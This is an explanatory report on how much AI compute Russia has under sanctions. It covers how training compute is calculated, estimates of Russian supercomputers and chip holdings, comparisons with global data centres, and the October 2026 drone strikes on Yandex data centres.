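# Russia's AI computing capacity and its access to foreign cloud services under sanctions

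## What does it take to train and run a frontier AI model?

Russia is one of the few countries whose companies train their own large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous collections of text to answer questions, translate and write code. These models are trained and run almost entirely on foreign chips, most of them from the American company Nvidia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies banned the export of such chips to Russia and barred dealings with several of the Russian companies that use them. How far those companies can still develop their models depends partly on politics and smuggling, and partly on how much arithmetic a model needs and how fast a given set of chips can do it, which are the same in every country.

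A few organisations do most of this work in Russia. Sber, the country's largest bank, is majority state-owned and develops the GigaChat models. Yandex runs the leading Russian search engine and a cloud business, which rents computers to customers over a network, and trains the models behind its assistant, Alice. VK owns the social network VKontakte and also rents out servers. MTS, the largest mobile operator, has a cloud subsidiary and an AI laboratory. T-Bank, an online bank that traded as Tinkoff until 2024, publishes open-weight models, whose learned numbers anyone can download, run and train further. It has built them largely on top of Chinese models. Selectel, a St Petersburg company, rents servers and data-centre space to other businesses. Moscow State University operates some of the country's main academic supercomputers.

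### Chips, memory and networks

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training starts with random values. The computer takes a stretch of text, uses the parameters to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one), measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then usually train the model further, on worked examples and by rewarding good answers. Inference is the use of the finished model, during which the parameters stay fixed and the computer only makes predictions. Almost all the work in both training and inference is multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a FLOP, and "compute" usually means the capacity to do very many of them.

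Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers use accelerators, chips that carry out thousands of these operations at once. The most common are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which made up over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Programmers control them through CUDA, the Nvidia platform on which most AI software was developed. Analysts usually measure mixed collections of chips in "H100-equivalents". The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that cost about $34,000 at release and has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers.

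A computer's quoted speed depends on the number format used. According to Epoch AI, halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. A cluster can therefore look about twice as powerful if its owner quotes its 8-bit speed instead of its 16-bit speed.

Memory sets a separate limit. A model's parameters have to be held in high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, and this memory is the chip's most expensive component. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 200 gigabytes and barely fits on three H100s. Training needs far more memory because the computer also has to store corrections and running averages for every parameter. A common set-up uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 3,200 gigabytes for this model, enough to fill 40 H100s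 before any text is processed.

Many recent models reduce the arithmetic they need, but not the memory, by dividing their parameters into groups and using only a few groups for each token. The parameters in use are called active parameters. If the invented model activates 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters for each token, it needs enough memory for all 200 billion but only as much arithmetic as a model a tenth its size.

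The chips also have to work together. Nvidia's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* explains that during training, each server handles part of the calculation, and the servers must regularly merge their results before continuing. Nvidia sells the networking equipment for this, but the point is not in dispute. A cluster is a set of chips connected by a network fast enough to do this. Larger clusters are harder to build. Dylan Patel of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis told DatacenterDynamics that connecting 100 chips is manageable, but that connecting thousands or tens of thousands brings "real difficulties".

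This is why a thousand chips scattered across several sites train a large model much more slowly than a thousand chips in one cluster. Suppose ten sites with a hundred accelerators each try to train the invented model jointly. Each training step might take a second or two of arithmetic, after which every site has to send out its corrections, a total of 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. This takes 32 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second line, so the chips would be idle more than nine-tenths of the time. Inside a single well-built cluster, where every chip has its own fast link, the same exchange takes well under a second.

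Engineers can reduce the problem by having the sites merge results less often, at some risk to the quality of the model. Large American companies may one day train across several sites to use spare electricity, but Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI data centers*, notes that linking sites adds points of failure and expects single-site training to remain the norm for now. Those companies would be linking their own sites, with matching chips, whereas a national total combines chips of different generations that belong to competing owners, and many of those chips are already in use by paying customers. Even chips in one building may not be suitable, because some owners build clusters without the networking that the most demanding AI work requires, according to the notes to Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters.

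### How much arithmetic, and how long

A simple rule gives the size of a training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 counts the operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Making a prediction takes two, because the computer multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the result to a running sum. Working backwards from the error to find the right correction takes about twice as many, which adds four more. Training the invented model, which has 20 billion active parameters, on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule is approximate and leaves out some of the extra computation that very long texts require. It also does not cover later training by reward, in which the model first generates the answers it learns from.

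The time follows from the size of the run and the speed of the cluster:

training time ≈ total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips actually deliver. It is always well below 100%, because chips lose time fetching numbers from memory, exchanging results and restarting after breakdowns. A well-run cluster typically reaches 30 to 50%. If the invented model is trained on 1,000 chips with the H100's peak speed and a utilisation of 40%, the cluster delivers 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and the run takes 3 million seconds, or 35 days.

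The formula also gives sensible answers for real systems. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, on 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which together peak at 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. In its list of large models, Epoch AI estimates that the training took roughly 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a utilisation of one third, the run would have taken about three months.

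A developer with fewer chips can compensate by training for longer, in theory twice as long with half the chips, but only up to a point. A model that takes two years to train is out of date when it is finished, and the cluster cannot be used for anything else in the meantime.

### Why inference is different

Running a model requires only the prediction step of training. This takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, the figure Finn uses in *How fast can an LLM go?*, which is a third of what the same token requires in training. But inference continues for as long as people use the model, while training happens once. Suppose the invented model has 10 million users, each using 10,000 tokens a day, including both input and output. After 300 days, inference will have used as much compute as the whole training run. Doubling the number of users would double the compute needed for inference.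 At 15% utilisation (inference is often less efficient than training), the service would occupy about 300 chips of H100 speed around the clock, and more at busy hours.

Those 300 chips do not have to be in one place. Each copy of the model needs enough memory for its parameters, which perhaps a single server of eight chips can provide, and the copies do not need to exchange data with one another. Distance from the user hardly matters either. In Epoch AI's example of a model in Texas and a user in Tokyo, the signal takes about 50 milliseconds to arrive, while the model takes roughly ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. An operator can therefore spread inference over many modest sites, using scattered chips that are useless for a big training run.

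According to Epoch AI, the median leading chip drops out of frontier training 3.9 years after its release, but it stays in wide use for other work. Older chips use more electricity for the same amount of computation. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, released in 2020.

FLOP per second is a poor guide to how well a chip runs a model. When a model writes, the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory for every new token, and unless it serves many users at once, it spends more time reading than calculating. In one worked example, Finn finds that the two times are equal when 295 tokens are processed together. Newer hardware is much better in this respect. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, calculated that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold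 in a year in which raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Owners of old chips miss that gain. Demand is rising too, and in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI considers a worldwide shortage of inference capacity likely if current trends continue. A shortage would raise the price of the best models for anyone who has to rent them.

### The scale of the frontier in late 2026

A frontier model is among the most capable in the world at the time. Their developers use clusters of a size that barely existed two years ago. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The table shows the five largest sites by computing capacity in Epoch AI's data for late November 2026. For contrast, it also includes Horinger, a large Chinese site that runs on Huawei's own chips (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*). The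 last column uses the time formula to estimate how long a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take if it used the whole site at 40% utilisation.

| Site | Main user | H100-equivalents | Power for computing (MW) | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 2 days |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 | 3 days |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 | 3.5 days |
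| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | 4 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 | 4 days |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei (owner) | 81,000 | 170 | 36 days |
| Invented cluster | none | 1,000 | about 1 | 8 years |

These are outside estimates that Epoch AI makes from satellite images, permits and company statements. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI estimates that four out of five of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It cautions on the same page that a site often runs many jobs for several users at once, so the times in the last column measure size and are not forecasts.

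The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Russia shares the remaining 18% or so with Europe, the Gulf states, Japan, India and the rest of the world.

Frontier training runs have turned out smaller than the size of the data centers would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the equivalent of some 100,000 H100s, and that the compute used in frontier runs was growing about fivefold a year. On that trend, a frontier model of late 2026 should need well over 10²⁷ FLOP. But in December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with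 under 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders' guesses had usually been too high.

Because the statement says "most", it would still be true if Anthropic's very largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more compute, as Vladimir Nesov observed in a forum reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Anthropic also has a stake in the matter. Several American laws apply their strictest rules to models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the company has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Still, only Anthropic knows the real numbers, and it has little obvious reason to understate them to the regulators it is lobbying.

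If the figure is right, countries with modest clusters are closer to the frontier than they would otherwise be, at least in raw compute. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine and a half months, and one of 10²⁵ in a month. But such a cluster would not give a country the methods that get so much capability out of 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and finding those also takes compute. According to 机器之心's account of his argument, a leading laboratory uses huge amounts of compute for experiments, generating artificial training data and reinforcement learning (training by reward), which is why Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

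## How much AI compute had Russia built up by autumn 2026?

Russia's largest publicly known cluster, Yandex's Chervonenkis, has about as much computing power as 500 H100s. All the Russian machines on the main international ranking together match about 1,600. The national total must be higher and could be equivalent to 12,000 H100s or more, but most of the difference is based on one anonymous account of what Sber has bought since 2022.

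### The machines on the Top500

The best public record is the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers published every June and November. Entry is voluntary. Owners run a benchmark called High Performance Linpack, which solves a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and submit the speed their machine reaches. Results are given in petaflops (10¹⁵ FLOP per second).

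Five Russian machines are on the November 2026 TOP500 list of supercomputers, according to OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026). Yandex owns the three fastest, Chervonenkis (107th), Galushkin (140th) and Lyapunov (172nd). Sber owns Christofari Neo (181st) and the older Christofari (273rd). All five have fallen since June, when Chervonenkis was 101st (TOP500, 2026), because other countries keep adding machines and nobody in Russia seems to have entered a new one since 2021.

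In November 2021, Russia had seven machines on the TOP500 list and ranked eighth in the world by combined speed, with Yandex's Chervonenkis in 19th place, according to ICT.Moscow's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021). That was a recent peak, although Russia had 12 machines on the list in 2012, according to OpenNET. Chervonenkis is still listed at 21.53 petaflops, but owners do not have to repeat the test, so the ranking would not show whether Yandex has since added or removed chips.

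Linpack speeds are a poor measure of AI compute because Linpack uses 64-bit arithmetic, while AI work uses 16-bit numbers or smaller ones. An A100 peaks at 19.5 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) in 64-bit arithmetic and at 312 in 16-bit, sixteen times as much. The number and type of chips are more useful. Yandex's *Supercomputers* lists 1,592 A100s for Chervonenkis, ICT.Moscow's *Galushkin* (2021) lists 1,088 for Galushkin, and ICT.Moscow's *Lyapunov* (2021) lists 1,096 for Lyapunov. Lyapunov's chips are an earlier version of the A100 with half the memory.

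Sber has been vaguer, with its cloud subsidiary saying only that Christofari Neo had "more than 700" A100s, Data Center Dynamics reported. But the exact number can be calculated from the core counts in TOP500's *SberCloud*. TOP500 counts both CPU cores and the processing blocks inside each GPU. An A100 has 108 such blocks, so a server with eight A100s and two 64-core CPUs has 8 × 108 + 128 = 992 cores. Christofari Neo has 98,208 cores, so it has exactly 99 servers and 792 A100s. The same method gives 75 servers for the first Christofari, each with 16 V100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2017), or 1,200 chips in all.

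The core counts work out to 195, 136 and 132 servers for the Yandex machines, while Yandex states 199, 136 and 137. Yandex probably ran the benchmark on slightly less than the whole machine in two cases. The Top500 data also come from the owners, so this is not an independent check, but a measured speed is hard to inflate. Chervonenkis would have needed at least about 1,100 A100s to reach 21.53 petaflops. These counts are about as good as public data get on what Yandex and Sber had in 2021.

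The mobile operator MTS's capacity is harder to estimate because there seems to be no public chip count for its machine, Grom. Grom was 294th on the list in November 2021 and has since dropped off. It ranked below Moscow State University's Lomonosov-2, which was 241st and reached 2.478 petaflops, according to Antipov's *Суперкомпьютеры России*, an October 2026 post on a Russian computer security site. If Grom used A100s, as the other Russian machines of that year did, it had at most 200.

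Moscow State University's newer machine, MSU-270, has never appeared on the list. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from *"Sunny Peak" of Sparrow Hills*, a 2024 investigation by T-invariant, an independent Russian science outlet.

The table gives the capacity of these machines in H100-equivalents, based on peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's specifications give 989 teraflops for the H100, 312 for the A100 and 125 for the V100, so an A100 counts as 0.315 of an H100 and a V100 as 0.126. The locations of the Yandex machines are from Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026).

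| Machine | Owner | Site | Year | Chips | Measured speed, 64-bit (petaflops) | H100-equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | Sasovo, Ryazan region | 2021 | 1,592 A100 | 21.53 | 502 | Yandex, TOP500 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | Vladimir | 2021 | 1,088 A100 | 16.02 | 343 | ICT.Moscow, TOP500 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | Sasovo, Ryazan region | 2021 | 1,096 A100 | 12.81 | 346 | ICT.Moscow, TOP500 |
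| Christofari Neo | Sber | Moscow | 2021 | 792 A100 | 11.95 | 250 | TOP500 |
| Christofari | Sber | Moscow | 2019 | 1,200 V100 | 6.67 | 152 | TOP500 |
| Grom | MTS | not public | 2021 or earlier | not public | below 2.48 | at most 65 | ICT.Moscow, Antipov |
| MSU-270 | Moscow State University | Moscow | 2023 | Nvidia, number not public | none | 100 to 400 | T-invariant |

The five machines with known chips have 4,568 A100s and 1,200 V100s, or about 1,590 H100-equivalents (4,568 × 312 ÷ 989 = 1,441 for the A100s and 1,200 × 125 ÷ 989 = 152 for the V100s). These figures predate October 2026, when drones struck both Yandex sites. Yandex later said that its three machines had survived and that it had moved them, according to Коммерсантъ's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы* (2026).

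All of these chips are well past the age at which a leading chip usually drops out of frontier training.

### MSU-270

Moscow State University's rector, Viktor Sadovnichy, announced the MSU-270 supercomputer on 30 August 2023. He put its performance at 400 petaflops and told the state news agency TASS that it might be the second or third most powerful in the world. At least ten people at the university told T-invariant that they had learned of it from the news. Even researchers who regularly used its predecessor, Lomonosov-2, had not heard it was coming, and one former employee said that "everything was done in secrecy".

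The university also set stricter rules for using MSU-270 than for its earlier machines. Any Russian university or research institute could apply for time on the earlier ones, and the university boasted of the work outsiders did on them. A full-time university employee must lead each project on MSU-270, and the project must first pass a selection process. An executive at a large supercomputer company said that "people in epaulettes" controlled the machine and that even inside the university only vetted groups could use it. T-invariant found one public offer of access to outsiders, made by Sadovnichy to the nuclear research institute in Dubna in November 2023.

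Most of T-invariant's sources are anonymous and several had left the university, so they may have had grievances. The new access rules are better documented because they appear in the university's own application documents. The application form also reserves the machine for work related to AI.

According to procurement records, the university held two tenders for the machine, each with a single bidder, and paid about 2.8 billion roubles ($25–28 million) in total. The records list every component under the brand SOLAR PEAK, which does not exist on the world market, but T-invariant matched the other specifications to Nvidia products and, for the switches, Huawei products. In the official photographs, one former employee recognised cabinets from the first Lomonosov and servers that imitate Nvidia's eight-GPU DGX.

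None of this gives a number of chips. The university reports 400 "AI petaflops" without stating the precision, and the phrase has no fixed meaning. For example, Antipov describes a more recent cluster at an unnamed top-ten Russian bank, with 22 H100 servers and over 700 petaflops in "low-precision" AI work. Servers of this type normally hold eight GPUs, which would make 176 H100s at about 4 petaflops each. That is four times the H100's ordinary 16-bit speed and matches Nvidia's figure for 8-bit numbers with sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speed when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros.

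The university's 400 petaflops would equal only about 100 H100s if it counted in the same way, or about 400 if it meant ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. The most likely figure may be in between, at about 200. Nvidia advertised its A100 server as delivering 5 AI petaflops (16-bit, with sparsity), so 80 servers, containing 640 A100s, would deliver exactly 400 petaflops and equal about 200 H100s. Each server would then have cost $310,000 to $350,000, including networking and storage. That price is believable for a buyer who had to pay intermediaries, but this is still guesswork.

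The rector's claim about world rank probably came from comparing figures on two different scales. In mid-2023 the second-fastest machine on the Top500 was Japan's Fugaku, with 442 petaflops, so a result of 400 would have come third. But Fugaku's figure is a measured speed in 64-bit arithmetic. Antipov warns against this comparison but still thinks MSU-270 could be much more powerful than Chervonenkis on some AI operations. That looks unlikely, because Chervonenkis's 1,592 A100s have a combined 16-bit peak of 497 petaflops without sparsity, which puts it ahead on every plausible reading of the university's number.

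The university also used to compile a national ranking, the Top50. Its compilers suspended it, saying that under current conditions the lists could lead people to misinterpret the statistics. Antipov dates the last edition to March 2023. Several market participants gave T-invariant a different explanation. They said that since February 2022, the parts for MSU-270 and for upgrades to the Yandex, Sber and MTS machines have come through grey or black imports, which the owners presumably don't want to advertise. If they are right, even the listed machines may now have more hardware than their entries show.

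### What the lists miss

Sber probably has the most important unlisted compute. In February 2025, *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025) quoted an anonymous AI expert with inside knowledge of the bank, who said it had accumulated around 9,000 GPUs since February 2022. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, which published the article, could not confirm the number. These chips would be in addition to the roughly 2,000 in Sber's two listed machines, because the newer of those, Christofari Neo, opened in 2021.

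The figure of 9,000 GPUs is plausible. At the H100's release price of $34,000, that many would cost about $300 million before any mark-up for smuggling, which Russia's largest bank can afford. But the source is anonymous, gave a round number and did not say which GPUs the bank had. GPUs vary widely in performance. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, reaches about 165 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, a sixth of an H100, and has 24 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. Nine thousand of these gaming cards would equal 1,500 H100s, while 9,000 A100s would equal 2,840. A bank that trains large models would much prefer data-centre chips, though under sanctions it may have taken whatever it could find.

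The report is also nearly two years old, and no later count seems to be public. There also seems to be no total for Yandex, the server company Selectel or Cloud.ru (formerly SberCloud). Cloud market figures measure spending. Российская газета's *Дорогие GPU и новые риски* (2026) puts Russian spending on cloud services for AI at 65.5 billion roubles in 2025, but converting that into a number of chips would require knowing the prices and how much of the money paid for software. Compute in private server rooms is even harder to count, and in a survey that Selectel helped to run, 12% of organisations said they were moving their AI work from the cloud to their own servers or planned to leave the cloud.

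Some other owners publish speeds without enough detail to interpret them. The online retailer Ozon has two clusters, Zayats and Volk ("Hare" and "Wolf"). Antipov notes that a recent company profile gives 20 petaflops for each, while earlier publications gave 20 for both together. Neither the profile nor the earlier publications state the precision. If the pair reach 40 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, they need about 2,050 A100s, or 650 H100-equivalents. If they reach 20 in 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, five H100s would be enough.

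The capacity of two research machines is easier to estimate, and both are small. The cHARISMa cluster at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow has a 16-bit peak of 91 petaflops, equal to about 90 H100s at most. Govorun, at the institute in Dubna, reaches 58 petaflops in low precision, or 60 H100s at most. The Higher School of Economics is preparing a second system with more than 360 petaflops at 4-bit precision, which converts to about 90 H100-equivalents at 16-bit. It had not yet launched when Antipov wrote.

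State and military machines are the ones with the least public information. T-invariant cites a report by the Russian technology outlet CNews, apparently from 2021, that a research centre called Modul had the country's second most powerful cluster of Nvidia DGX servers. Large defence organisations founded Modul in the early 1990s. There is no chip count, and the cluster has not appeared among the Russian entries on the Top500. If a defence contractor could have one of the country's strongest AI clusters before the sanctions without entering it in any ranking, there may well be other unranked clusters now.

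### A low and a high total

The next table adds up everything with a usable number. The low column counts each ambiguous speed as 8-bit with sparsity and leaves out the report about Sber. The high column uses the interpretation of each speed that most favours the owner and still seems possible, and counts all 9,000 of Sber's GPUs as H100s.

| Machines | Low (H100-equivalents) | High (H100-equivalents) |
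|---|---|---|
| Yandex's three and Sber's two listed machines | 1,590 | 1,590 |
| MSU-270 | 100 | 400 |
| MTS Grom | 0 | 65 |
| Unnamed bank's H100 cluster | 175 | 175 |
| Ozon's two clusters | 5 | 650 |
| cHARISMa and Govorun | 60 | 150 |
| Sber's reported purchases since 2022 | 0 | 9,000 |
| **Total** | **1,930** | **12,030** |

The low total is almost certainly too low. It assumes that Sber has bought no accelerators since February 2022 and Yandex none since 2021, and both companies have kept developing language models throughout. The high total is generous about Sber, since the A100 was still Nvidia's main data-centre chip at the start of that period. If all 9,000 were A100s, the high total would fall to about 5,900. But it also leaves out whatever Yandex, VK, T-Bank, Cloud.ru, Selectel and the armed forces have bought in recent years, and anything Sber has bought since early 2025. (There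 may be a little double counting too, as the unnamed bank could be Sber.)

A reasonable guess is that Russia had about 10,000 H100-equivalents of AI compute by autumn 2026, though the evidence does not rule out half or double that. The estimate is based on peak speeds, and Russian owners may get less out of their chips than others do. An engineer familiar with Nvidia's rules told T-invariant that buyers without Nvidia's support lose 20 to 30% of performance.

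The total is also a poor guide to the largest model anyone in Russia could train, because the chips are split between several owners. The biggest machine with a known chip count has 502 H100-equivalents. Sber could have a much larger one if it has connected most of its reported GPUs into a single cluster, but Dobrynin's source did not say whether it has.

### Compared with the rest of the world

On any of these estimates, Russia's share of the world's AI compute is tiny. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2, the largest AI site, has more than a hundred times the compute of the high estimate for Russia, and Huawei's Horinger site has nearly seven times as much. Sber may have gathered 9,000 GPUs in three years, whereas Dobrynin says Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 in 2024 alone.

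Comparing electricity use gives a similar result. The published figures for Yandex's three machines total 1.24 megawatts, a thousandth of the power for computing at Colossus 2. These figures probably understate what the machines draw at full load, since a single A100 can use 400 watts, but not by enough to change the comparison meaningfully.

There seems to be no published estimate of Russia's share. Epoch AI's figures focus on the largest holders. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) reports that, by those figures, five American companies had 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An upper limit for Russia can be worked out from the world's five largest AI sites, which are all American and have about 4.85 million H100-equivalents between them. If the United States has 72% of the total, which is its share of the compute delivered since 2022,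 the world must have at least 6.7 million. Russia's high total would then be at most 0.18% of the world's compute and its low total at most 0.03%. If Yandex had secretly bought another 9,000 H100s, the limit would rise to only about 0.3%.

Russia's share of the Top500 looks similar but measures a different quantity. Its five machines on the list have a combined measured speed of 69 petaflops out of 19,570, or 0.35%. But the list covers scientific supercomputing much better than AI, both in Russia and elsewhere. None of the world's five largest AI sites is in its top ten, and the first-place machine, LineShine in Shenzhen, uses ordinary processors instead of GPUs. TOP500 (2026) lists LineShine's speed as 2,198 petaflops, about 102 times that of Chervonenkis.

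Nebius, the Dutch cloud firm of Yandex co-founder Arkady Volozh, came out of Yandex and can legally buy current Nvidia chips. In 2025 it opened a machine in Iceland with a 64-bit peak of 338 petaflops (The Moscow Times, 2025). That is more than eleven times the peak of Chervonenkis and 3.6 times the combined peak of all five Russian machines.

Kazakhstan is closer to Russia's scale. It has two machines on the Top500, Alem.Cloud and AI-Farabium. Judging by their core counts, they have 464 and 400 H200s, chips that match the H100's arithmetic speed but have more memory. Together they equal 864 H100s, compared with 1,590 for Russia's five listed machines, or about 400 without Yandex's three. This may be why Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), an article by T-invariant, warned that Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan as early as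 November. The warning is reasonable if only Top500 machines are counted, but less so if Sber's unlisted chips exist. Yandex's three machines make up 62% of the low estimate of Russia's total and only 10% of the high estimate.

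## What did the drone strikes of October 2026 do to that compute?

Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres between 8 and 11 October 2026, including both sites that housed the company's supercomputers. All three supercomputers, together equal to about 1,190 H100s, went offline. Yandex says that they survived undamaged and that it is setting them up elsewhere, but nobody outside the company seems to have checked these claims, and Yandex has given no restart date. Drones later hit a Sber data centre, which could matter more because Sber may own most of Russia's AI chips.

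### Five sites in two weeks

The first strike hit Sasovo, a town in the Ryazan region southeast of Moscow, on the night of 7–8 October. Yandex kept two supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, in a data centre it opened there in 2014. NASA's satellite fire maps showed a blaze at the site shortly after 2 a.m., according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). Yandex confirmed that a drone attack had started a fire in part of the site, and it suspended operations there. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that connectivity on Yandex's network fell to around 70% of normal that day.

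The following night drones hit Yandex's largest data centre, in Kaluga, southwest of Moscow. None of the three supercomputers stood there. Yandex said that the attack had "completely disabled" several modules, the separate blocks that make up the site (Meduza, *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out*, 2026). On the night of 10–11 October drones struck a site in Vladimir, east of Moscow, which housed the third supercomputer, Galushkin. The whole site shut down, and Yandex announced that its cloud platform was "operating in emergency mode" (Antoniuk, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, 2026).

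Drones hit three of Yandex's six large data centres within four days, and two of those stopped entirely. People could not order taxis, pay or read their email, and in some households the Alice voice assistant stopped responding. Yandex had prepared for the loss of one site by regularly switching off a data centre in drills and moving its work to the other five, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. Moving work elsewhere only helps if the remaining sites have spare capacity, and an analyst quoted by Meduza thought Yandex had run out.

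By 23 October drones had also struck a Sber data centre and a VKontakte server farm, bringing the total to five sites in five regions, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). It is unclear how many of Sber's AI chips, if any, were at the Sber site. If Sber has the 9,000 GPUs that an anonymous expert described in 2025, and kept a large share of them there, Russia could have lost more AI compute in this strike than in the three on Yandex together. There seem to be no reports of strikes on Russian data centres since October.

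### What each side says about the targets

Ukraine calls the strikes retaliation. "We always respond in kind," Volodymyr Zelensky told reporters after the first strikes on Yandex, according to Antoniuk. Russia had begun attacking Ukrainian data centres in September and damaged at least six, along with infrastructure of the telecoms firms Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom. One attack, on 23 September, disrupted fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv.

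Moscow justified its own attacks on data centres by saying that Ukraine's armed forces used them. The Russian Defence Ministry also called the attacks a "forced digital detox", according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. The ministry said less about the strikes on Russia. After the Sasovo strike, it reported intercepting drones over several regions but did not mention any damage. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, was more open and called the attack on Yandex "unprecedented".

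The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir, and Zelensky's comments, suggest that the target at Sasovo was much more likely the data centre than the machine-tool plant. Antoniuk wrote on the day of the Sasovo strike that it was unclear whether the drones were aimed at the plant, the data centre or both. Britain has sanctioned the plant since 2024 for its work with the defence sector. Zelensky spoke of answering attacks on data centres but did not mention AI, so Ukraine may have hit the supercomputers only because they were in large, important data centres.

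### How smoke can ruin a server

Yandex cools its servers with outside air, a method called direct free cooling. Fans pull the air through filters and past the servers, and the warm air leaves the building. This saves a lot of electricity compared with cooling and recirculating indoor air, as many data centres do. On its page *energy efficiency*, Yandex reports that in 2022 its newer sites, including Sasovo and Vladimir, used 0.15 watts on cooling and other overheads for each watt of computing, against a world average of 0.55.

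But smoke can come in with the air. Four specialists explained the danger to T-invariant, whose article Meduza republished on 15 October. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, and the metal tracks on a server's circuit boards are so close together that tiny particles can bridge them, causing short circuits that burn out the boards. Other products of the fire corrode the contacts. A server can therefore fail even if the flames never reach its rack, and the risk depends heavily on the state of the filters.

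Whether a server can be saved also depends on when its power went off. A short circuit needs current, so a server that shut down before the soot settled may work again after careful cleaning. The residue keeps corroding the metal even without power until it is removed, which is a reason to get machines out of a smoky building quickly. T-invariant estimated that cleaning could take months and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years, because Russian buyers have trouble getting new ones.

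Liquid cooling would reduce the risk because a coolant carries heat away from the hottest chips, so less air has to blow over the boards. Yandex said in the summer of 2026 that it was beginning to install liquid cooling. It designed "sidecars", extra racks in which the liquid passes its heat to the air, to avoid rebuilding its existing sites. The specialists thought liquid-cooled parts would be safer in a fire but doubted that Yandex had finished converting its data centres. The three supercomputers date from 2021 and were presumably still air-cooled.

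Even a finished conversion of this type would not keep smoke out. The sidecars release their heat into the room, which a free-cooled building removes by drawing in more outside air. Operators could close the intakes during a fire, but would then have to switch off most of the servers within minutes to stop them overheating.

### Did the supercomputers survive?

T-invariant reported on 15 October that all three supercomputers were out of service indefinitely and had probably suffered serious fire and smoke damage. The first claim was well supported. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that Yandex itself had said that Sasovo had "completely halted" and that Vladimir was offline. T-invariant inferred the damage from the way Yandex cools its buildings, which was reasonable at the time because Yandex was refusing to say whether the supercomputers were damaged.

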